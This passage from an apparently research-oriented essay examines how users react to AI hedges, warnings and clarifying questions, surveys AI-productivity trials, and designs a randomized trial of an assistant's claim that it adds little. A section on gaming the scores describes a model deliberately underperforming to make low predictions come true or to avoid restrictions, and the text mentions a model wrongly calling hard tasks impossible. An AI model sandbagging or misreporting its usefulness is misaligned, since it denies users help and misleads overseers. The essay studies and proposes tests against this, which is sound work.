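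Users who have good judgment of their own have to heed warnings very reliably to benefit from an imperfect assistant. Take again the researcher who picks the better proposal 77% of the time alone, and the assistant that is 90% reliable on a quarter of pairs and no better than a coin toss on the rest. Suppose the assistant attaches a warning to exactly those coin tosses, and the researcher heeds a share h of the warnings but otherwise follows the assistant. Their accuracy is

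0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × [0.77h + 0.50(1 − h)].

If the researcher heeds every warning, this comes to 80%. If they heed half, it is 70%, well below what they would manage alone. They have to heed about 84% of the warnings to do as well as they would without the assistant.

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a much smaller effect. People agreed with 73% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 81% in the group that saw no hedges. People who had not seen the AI's answers gave the same ones 58% of the time, so by this rough measure the hedge removed about a third of the AI's influence. The experiment tested non-experts on medical questions, which differ from research proposals, but the remaining influence is large enough to suggest that a hedged verdict still sways people most of the way an unhedged one would. This is one argument for sometimes leaving the verdict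 out.

### Showing programmers where to look

Programmers can test their work, so it is easier to see whether a signal helped them. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three small tasks, each with a flawed solution from Codex, an early code-writing model. The programmers had ten minutes to correct each solution. They saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the words the model had been least likely to write, and one with highlights on the words programmers were most likely to change.

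| | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Words the model was unlikely to write | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Words programmers were likely to change | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

Highlighting the words to which the model gave a low probability did not help. A new variable can have any of a hundred names, so whichever name the model picks has a low probability even though nothing is wrong with it. Highlighting the code most likely to be changed saved about a minute compared with highlighting improbable words, a statistically significant difference. Its advantage over code without highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

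These highlights were also better than a real assistant could reliably produce today. Vasconcelos and colleagues based them on the changes nine other programmers made when correcting the same solutions. Even so, in one task a programmer could fix only the highlighted code, pass all the tests and still leave an error in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who had these highlights for that task did so. About as many made the same mistake without them, but those with the highlights submitted sooner.

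The useful signal in this experiment predicted what the user would have to do next. In research advice, a similar signal would mark the assumption that an experienced researcher would most likely want to check, such as whether a data set is available, even if the model showed no uncertainty when stating it.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns doubtful passages in long written answers into a ranked list of things to check, with background and possible next steps for each. Eighteen people used both this system and an ordinary display of confidence cues, with limited time for checking. With the list, they checked more efficiently, chose better targets and found the work less demanding. The sample is small and the task was checking facts, but ranking what to verify should matter even more in a research plan, where each check may take a day.

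An earlier part of the same project shows why users need this help. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything that seemed uncertain in articles written by a model. When they knew little about a subject, they often doubted the whole text instead of particular points. One reader wasn't sure whether they were uncertain about a passage.

Researchers who feel sure they can judge AI-written code don't seem to check it any more or less than those who feel less sure. In a survey with 462 responses, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found practically no correlation (0.05) between this confidence and the number of ways people checked the code. Confidence did correlate with being able to do the task alone (0.30) and with trusting the tool to do it (0.33). For people who trust the tool, feeling able to judge its output may just be another form of that trust.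 The survey counted the kinds of checks people used but didn't measure their quality, so a person who ran one very good test would appear to have checked little.

Less experienced developers have the most to gain from better signals. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a report in which they described both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' output. These are self-reports, and developers often misjudge how much faster AI makes them. Checking does take time, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

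### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to leave a question open, and advice can make people less willing to do that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI first. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

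In the first experiment, people without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those with access declined only 6% of the time. The other four experiments had similar results. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's average rating was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Without a financial incentive, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers, as well as answering questions people would otherwise have declined.

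In their fourth experiment, with 843 participants, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing, so an answer was worth giving only if it had at least a 50% chance of being right. Participants with these incentives saw a reminder of the payments at every question.

| | Said "I don't know" | Right answers |
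|---|---|---|
| No AI, no incentive | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, incentive | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no incentive | 2% | 11% |
| AI, incentive | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and were right more often. But they still answered far too many questions. At these rates, people with AI lost about six cents per question on average, while people without it lost half a cent.

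The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, as many search engines now do, and the advice affected people even though they hadn't sought it out. Without incentives, only 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The AI tools they use every day are usually right about simple facts, so it is reasonable for someone who has no idea of the answer to a film question to follow one. The experiments show how much harm this can do when the tool is unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

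In research, the comparable risk is that a student stops treating a question as open once an assistant has recommended a proposal. Even if the assistant rightly says that nobody can know the answer yet, a recommendation in the same reply may outweigh that message. These experiments did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so they can't show whether hedging would have made participants more willing to answer "I don't know." The results of a film quiz may also not carry over to research decisions, because a student about to spend a year on a project has far more at stake than 10 cents and may check the advice much more carefully.

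### Clarifying questions can lower scrutiny

A question from the assistant also signals uncertainty, since the user can see from it that something is missing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such questions affect the way people read the answer that follows. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of every three answers broke one of the requirements the participant had been given.

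In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their choice, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |

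People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they did not trust the assistant more in general. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than a fault elsewhere (43%).

Some of this extra acceptance was deserved. Answers given without asking questions chose between people's possible preferences at random, while answers that followed questions fitted the preferences people had stated, so people had less reason to ask for changes to them. But a better fit doesn't explain why participants pointed out the fault less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%). They seem to have taken the question as evidence that the assistant had dealt with that part properly.

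This slightly weakens the case for clarifying questions, except those whose answers would change the recommendation. If an assistant asks a student, "Do you need a result before May?", the student may conclude that the proposal it recommends can be finished by May. The assistant should state whether it checked the schedule, because the student is now less likely to check it. Zheng and colleagues tested shopping and travel decisions with requirements that people could compare against a list. Faults in a research plan are harder to spot, so users may scrutinize the plan less to begin with, and clarifying questions may reduce that scrutiny by less.

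### Warning fatigue

People in these experiments saw a handful of warnings in a single session, while someone who works with an assistant every day may see thousands. Computer security research gives some idea of how people respond to frequent warnings. Most quantitative studies of security warnings, such as those about unsafe websites and phishing emails, have found that users dismiss them more often than the designers would want, according to the review in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026). Some researchers attribute this to habituation, meaning that people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Others think many users misunderstand the warnings, which would call for better wording instead of fewer warnings.

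Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, and these requests have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. These users accepted the risk because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

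These reports show that automatic approval played a part in many failures, but not how often users ignore requests, because sessions in which nothing went wrong don't produce reports. Asking for approval also differs from expressing doubt, because an agent may have to ask before deleting a folder even when it is quite sure that doing so is right. Nobody seems to have published field data on what programmers do when a coding agent tells them it is probably wrong.

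Fatigue also makes users' behaviour a poor guide to what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and deadlines rather than preference. A tool that asked less often because of these approvals would be acting on a preference its users may not have. Similarly, if a student clicks past ten warnings about weak evidence, an assistant that adapts to its users might infer that the student doesn't care about evidence.

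One remedy is to save the strongest warnings for mistakes that are hard to undo, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests for permissions. In research, an assistant could leave out a doubt about which paper to read first, but it should prominently flag a doubt about a plan that will use up the only samples.

Another approach is to mark only the answers that deserve more confidence. The assistant in the proposal example has to warn on three quarters of its answers, and the researcher has to heed nearly all of those warnings. The assistant could instead explain once that its choices between proposals are usually no better than a coin toss, then mark the quarter on which it has a good record. This conveys the same information with a third as many signals. A researcher who overlooks a mark falls back on their own judgment, which is safer than overlooking a warning and relying on a poor answer. No experiment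 has compared the two approaches.

### Why confident answers tend to win

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges went with the largest gain in accuracy but the lowest willingness to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 with no hedges). One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Willingness was 3.36 with impersonal hedges, so people may object less to uncertainty than to an assistant that seems unsure of itself. The scale measured willingness to use the system in general, so it is only indirect evidence of which of two answers people would choose.

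Such preferences matter because developers use them in training. They commonly show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a hedge, and people choose the one without it 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to score the unhedged answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The assistant is then trained to get high scores, so it can gain about 0.41 by deleting the hedge from any answer, correct or not.

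People who notice a mistake may reverse their preference. Say that they then choose the hedged version 80% of the time, which makes deleting the hedge cost 1.39 points, and that the reward model learns to recognise the mistakes they notice. For answers that are wrong 40% of the time, with people noticing a share s of the mistakes, deleting the hedge changes the average score by

0.41 × (1 − 0.4s) − 1.39 × 0.4s,

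which is positive unless s is above about 57%. The 60% and 80% are invented, but the calculation shows why the problem should be worse for research advice. A rater can run code and see it fail. Hardly anyone can tell in ten minutes that a recommended proposal is the weaker one, so s is close to zero and training would reward the assistant for sounding sure.

This fits the earlier claim that reward models favour confident wording whether or not the answer is correct. Satisfaction ratings could have a similar effect. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher satisfaction ratings to the assistant that asked questions, but they also accepted more of its faulty answers. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in accepted errors.

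Calibration rewards avoid the problem on questions with known answers, because they score confidence against outcomes rather than people's preferences. For research advice, a developer could instead ask users to rate an answer again once they know how the project went. A student who followed a confident recommendation and spent a year on a failed project might then prefer the version that began with "I'm not sure", but the developer would have to wait a year for that rating.

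## How could an assistant's claim that it adds little be tested?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews and identified birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. An accuracy test would have given the AI the same score on both tasks, but it added 14 points on the reviews and nine on the birds, even though it was worse at identifying birds than the people it helped.

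Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The claim "I add little" concerns only the comparison with people alone. On the hotel reviews, people with the AI did worse than the AI by itself, but they would have been wrong to turn it off. The experiments are older than nearly every assistant now in use, but the distinction between the two comparisons still applies.

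A student who has chosen a proposal with the assistant's help can't go back and choose without having read the advice. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) explains that medical researchers have the same problem, because a patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the effect on one patient. The effect can be measured only as an average over many patients or, for the assistant, over many tasks.

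### Why not ask the users?

Users can badly misjudge how much an assistant helps them. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

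They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The programmers predicted task times reasonably well, both with and without AI, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they misjudged the difference between their times with AI and without it, and the value AI adds depends on that difference.

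The programmers were also free not to use the AI tools, but in the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, they used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they could. A programmer who knew when the tools helped would have used them only then and lost no time. On a task that takes two hours without AI, an accurate "you would do as well without me" could have saved them about 23 minutes. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, like the experienced statistician's tasks in the earlier example.

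The tools were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% does not measure the effect of current assistants, but the mistaken beliefs may have persisted. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The gap exists partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI but matters little to the project.

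METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The cases are few, but they are a good reason not to test an assistant's claim against user ratings.

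### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures, and that the trial could no longer measure it reliably.

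Many programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Holding back such tasks lowers the measured gain without changing the real one. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

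The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial also missed large, open-ended projects, which are the most like research, because they were hard to describe as a task.

METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), avoids the refusals by letting everybody use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares the two assistants cleanly, but it can't show how either compares with no assistant.

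*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a separate METR assessment of a whole company, Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It suggests that current assistants add a good deal to AI development, but it doesn't measure how much they help one person or how much their advice on a research choice adds. So current assistants probably save programmers time, but METR has no reliable figure for how much, and the 2025 slowdown should not be cited as a current result.

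### Much more code, slightly more software

Even a correct measure of speed can mislead if it covers the wrong stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

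Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people still have to review and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort at the next stage. In a simplified version with two equally weighted stages, output is

[0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1 and the amount of code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by 24%. With an unlimited supply of code it would rise by only 26%.

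Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier rather than running a randomised trial, so their results could be skewed if people adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

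To test whether an assistant adds anything to a student's judgment, a trial has to evaluate the research proposal the student chooses to pursue. Counting proposals would show a large gain, because an assistant can write ten in an afternoon, but the student will still pursue only one.

### A trial for the claim

The trial needs short tasks with an outcome that somebody can score. Choices between proposals would do, with experts' preferences as the standard, as in TASTE. So would experiment-design problems with a hidden final score, as in TasteVal. It could then run like this:

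1. The developer fixes the tasks and the measure of success before recruiting anyone, so that users can't hold tasks back.
2. A user describes the task as they normally would. The assistant privately states two probabilities: that this user will succeed alone, and that they will succeed with its help. If these are 50% and 60%, its predicted gain is ten points.
3. A coin toss decides whether the user gets the assistant.
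4. The user works under the same time limit either way, so any time spent reading and checking advice counts against the assistant. Judges who don't know about the coin toss score the result.
5. The developer sorts the tasks into groups by predicted gain. In each group, the measured gain is the success rate with the assistant minus the success rate without it.

If the assistant is well calibrated about its usefulness, the measured gain will be near zero on tasks where it predicted no gain and about 20 points on tasks where it predicted 20.

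Asking the assistant for two probabilities, that the user succeeds alone and that the user succeeds with help, has an advantage over asking only for the gain, because each can be checked against outcomes. The Brier score can grade the first on tasks done without the assistant and the second on tasks done with it. This would show, for instance, that an assistant judges its own help correctly but underestimates its users. The developer still needs to compare the predicted gain with the actual gain, because two predictions that are each five points off in opposite directions make the predicted gain wrong by ten.

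The coin toss is necessary. *UpliftBench* (2026), a test of methods for predicting such gains, sorts cases into ten groups by predicted gain and notes that the comparison within a group is valid only if treatment was random. Ordinary records of who used the assistant and who didn't could mislead, because people often turn to an assistant when they are stuck. The tasks done with it would then be harder, and it could look useless even if it had helped a lot.

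Nobody seems to have run this trial with an assistant's own predictions. The closest is a reanalysis of METR's second trial, which recorded programmers' predictions before each coin toss. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. That would mean people have some idea of where AI helps them. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying several approaches on the data, partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margin of error.

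### How many tasks would it take?

Suppose users succeed on 50% of tasks alone and 60% with the assistant. A common standard is that a trial should have an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The number of tasks needed in each arm is then roughly

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. Slightly different formulas give up to 393, so about 390 per arm is a fair figure, or 780 tasks in total.

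Those 780 tasks would show only that the assistant helps on average. To test its claims that it adds little, the developer has to show that the gain is larger on some tasks than on others, which by the same method requires many more tasks.

| What the trial should establish | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds 10 points on average | 780 |
| It adds 10 points where it predicts a gain and nothing where it predicts none | 3,100 |
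| It adds 20 points where it predicts a gain and nothing where it predicts none | 750 |
| It adds less than 5 points where it says "I add little" (true gain: zero) | 3,100 |

The last row is there because failing to find a gain is not evidence that there is none. A trial with 40 tasks would nearly always miss a ten-point gain. Xu and Yadlowsky recommend setting a tolerable error in advance and then showing that the real error is unlikely to be larger. For "I add little", a tolerance of five points seems reasonable, but confirming the claim would then take as much work as the comparison between groups.

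All these figures assume that tasks are independent. If the same few users do most of them, the trial needs more.

The programmers in METR's first trial earned $150 an hour for tasks of about two hours, so 3,100 such tasks would cost $930,000. Choosing between two short proposals takes perhaps 20 minutes, so 3,100 choices would cost about $155,000 at the same rate, plus the cost of the expert panel. Experiment design is far more expensive: an expert's run in TasteVal cost $9,123, so even 780 runs would cost about $7 million.

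A developer can run the test with fewer tasks by adjusting for their difficulty, as Becker and colleagues did with the programmers' own time estimates. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, the adjustment removes 36% of the random variation, so the test needs about a third fewer tasks.

Running a small trial and fitting a statistical model to predict each user's gain would be riskier. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) found that, in simulated medical trials with small and even medium-sized samples, such models predicted harm for some patients even when the treatment harmed nobody. An assistant trained on such predictions might send away a group of users it would have helped.

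### Penalising false modesty as well as overselling

A test should penalize an assistant both for overselling, when it predicts a large gain and delivers none, and for false modesty, when it says "I add little" but would have helped. Developers have good reason to worry about overselling, but if the test penalized only that, an assistant could get a perfect score by attaching the disclaimer to every response.

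The table compares six hypothetical assistants on a set of tasks where an assistant's best efforts add 20 points half the time and nothing the other half. It assumes a trial large enough to measure every gain exactly. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between predicted and measured gain.

| Assistant | Calibration error | Difference in measured gain between its groups | Average gain for users |
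|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0 or 20 points, correctly | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Always predicts 0 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Always predicts 20 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Always predicts 10 | 0 | none | 10 |
| Predicts 0 on half of the useful tasks as well, and gives poor help there | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Always predicts 0, and gives poor help everywhere | 0 | none | 0 |

An assistant that says it adds little on every task is penalized as much as one that oversells itself on every task. It also earns no credit for discrimination, because it never identifies the tasks where it would help. An assistant that always predicts its average gain is perfectly calibrated but just as uninformative. The developer should also compute the error separately in each group, because an assistant whose predictions were exactly reversed would still predict the right gain on average.

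The same applies to groups of users. If an assistant underestimates its value to newcomers by ten points and overestimates it to specialists by ten, the errors cancel in the overall figure, but both groups get bad advice about when to rely on it.

### How a model could game the scores

The last two assistants in the table have perfect calibration because they make their modest predictions come true. Comparing users assigned by coin toss to get the assistant's help or no help does not expose this, because if the help was poor, there really was no gain.

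A model could behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose training rewards a model when its predicted gain matches the measured one. The model then gets as much reward for predicting a small gain and giving weak help as for predicting a large gain and delivering it, and weak help is easier to produce. Rewarding the gain itself as well as the accurate prediction would remove that incentive, much as calibration training has to reward correct answers as well as honest confidence. This would do less to deter a model that had learned to look weak for some other reason, such as to avoid restrictions on capable models.

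To check for deliberate underperformance, a developer could have one copy of the model predict how much it will add and another copy, which never sees the prediction, give the help. A better test is to insert a prediction at random, so that on the same task some copies start from "I expect to add little" and others from "I expect to add a lot". If judges find the help worse after the low prediction, the prediction is affecting the work. This test needs no users, so it costs little, but it would miss a model that recognises for itself which tasks to do badly.

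Adding a second assistant to the trial would catch some of those cases. If an older and generally weaker model adds 20 points on tasks where the new one claims to add nothing, the new one's claim is false in the sense that matters to the user, even though its own measured gain is zero. A comparison like this could have exposed Claude Opus 4.5's claim to Ryan Greenblatt that tasks were impossible when they were only hard. But it can't be made on tasks that no other model can do.

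A developer can also inflate the average gain by picking tasks that users are bad at. The gain could also rise because regular users have lost practice and do worse without the assistant, so a developer should include people who seldom use one. Scoring the decision instead of a written report avoids the risk that judges might mistake polished prose for good judgment.

### Does the message help anyone?

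Even when accurate, the message "you would do as well without me" may be useless if users ignore it. A second experiment would therefore give everyone the assistant and vary only the message. One group sees it whenever the assistant predicts no gain, another never sees it, and a third sees it as often as the first but on random tasks.

The test needs the third group because even randomly placed hedges made people more accurate in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If random messages work as well as accurate ones, the benefit doesn't come from the assistant knowing how useful it is.

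The developer should assign each user, rather than each task, to a group, because a message on Monday may affect what the user does on Tuesday. The developer should then measure the quality of users' decisions, the time they spend, and whether they ask a colleague or run a pilot study. These measurements should include tasks without a message, because a newcomer who reads "I add little" three times might stop consulting the assistant on the problems where it would help most.

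The message could have only a small effect on accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, though those experiments did not test a message about added value. On pairs where the assistant is no better than a coin toss, the researcher who is right 77% of the time alone would be right only 50% of the time if they always followed the assistant. If the message led them to use their own judgment on a third of those pairs, their accuracy would rise to 59%. Detecting that difference would take about 480 pairs in each of two groups, counting only pairs where the assistant would show the message.

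This experiment is easier to staff than the first because nobody has to work without AI, but it can't replace the first. If users ignore the assistant after reading the message and do no worse, the message was probably harmless. The assistant might still have helped them if they had used it properly.

### Cheaper evidence

The test can also be run without a coin toss. Users write down their choice before they see any advice, then revise it if they wish, and an expert panel scores both choices without knowing which came first. If the advice turns a wrong choice into a right one on 15% of tasks and a right one into a wrong one on 5%, the gain is ten percentage points. Detecting that gain takes about 155 tasks, compared with 780 using a coin toss, because each task gives a result both with and without advice. But users who know that help is coming may put less thought into their first choice,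 which would make the assistant look more helpful than it is. The method also misses any benefit of working with the assistant from the start.

This is probably the best low-effort option for the student with two proposals. The student can do it alone by noting a preference before asking and counting how often the advice changes it. Without a panel, the student can't tell from the count whether the changes were improvements, but if the advice almost never changes anything, "I add little" is probably true for that student's choices.

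A developer can test the claim by replaying old sessions, which requires no new work from users. The developer takes records of people who worked without AI, gives the assistant what those people knew at some point, and asks experts whether its advice contains anything useful that the people didn't later find themselves. Anthropic did a version of this with its researchers' wrong turns. If the advice contains nothing new and useful, that strongly supports the assistant's claim that it adds little. Useful new advice is weaker evidence that the assistant would have helped, since people often fail to use good advice, as they did in the British medical study.

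A second model can also estimate what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models judge how long an engineer without AI would have needed for work done with it. It describes the estimates as noisy, and as an upper limit on the time saved because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI. AI reviewers can also be swayed by a persuasive write-up, so they are poor judges of whether it added anything.

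#### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own shortcomings. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions", in which a model writes its answer and then a separate confession. The reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a skipped step. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. In separate research, models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit to hidden goals.

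*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter into a small set of added weights that are switched off while the model does the task. Training the reporter therefore can't make the model worse at the task, which could in principle happen if the same weights did both.

An assistant's confession after a task could reveal that it deliberately held back, or which checks it skipped. But the value it added depends on what the user would have done without it, which the assistant can't learn from its own behaviour. Confessions are therefore much better suited to warning that an answer may be wrong than to showing that the user didn't need the assistant.

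Such claims also need retesting after every round of training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on the same arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions were about equally good, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but one admitted only 26% of its failures and another admitted 90%. In a further test, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%.

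Feng and colleagues found that behaviour was much more stable when training specified exactly when it should occur. They taught the model to open with a polite phrase when the prompt ended in one marker and to omit the phrase when it ended in another, and 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The puzzles are far from research advice and the main model was tiny, but admissions also varied widely in a model about 20 times larger. If the result carries over, a developer can't infer from equal ability scores that a new version is as candid as the last. The same may be true of "I add little", which ordinary training doesn't reward either.

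### Why a developer might not run the trial

A full trial of 3,100 tasks takes months, and the leading developers now release new models every few months, so the results might apply to a model that few people still use. The cost is small for these companies. A bigger deterrent is that a published finding that an assistant adds nothing to some kind of work would help competitors' sales teams, especially if the competitors had published nothing comparable.

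The message also costs the developer revenue, because a user who learns that they can manage alone will use the assistant less, and many customers pay by use. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, even the hedge "I'm not sure, but" was associated with less willingness to use the system. An assistant that wrongly says it adds little sends away users who would have benefited, so the developer loses revenue and has a reason to fix the error. Overselling costs the developer much less, at least until users notice.

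Companies may also want to keep the data secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The assessment was about progress inside the company, not whether assistants admit to being unhelpful, but a trial with the company's own researchers, the easiest experts for it to recruit, would produce much the same kind of data.

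Employers have the opposite incentive, since they pay for both the assistant and the time that staff spend checking it. A large company or university could do the random assignment itself, and it wouldn't need the developer's cooperation because anyone can ask for the assistant's predictions in the prompt. Some staff would refuse to work without AI, as METR found, but most of them could probably be persuaded to do so for a 20-minute choice between two proposals.
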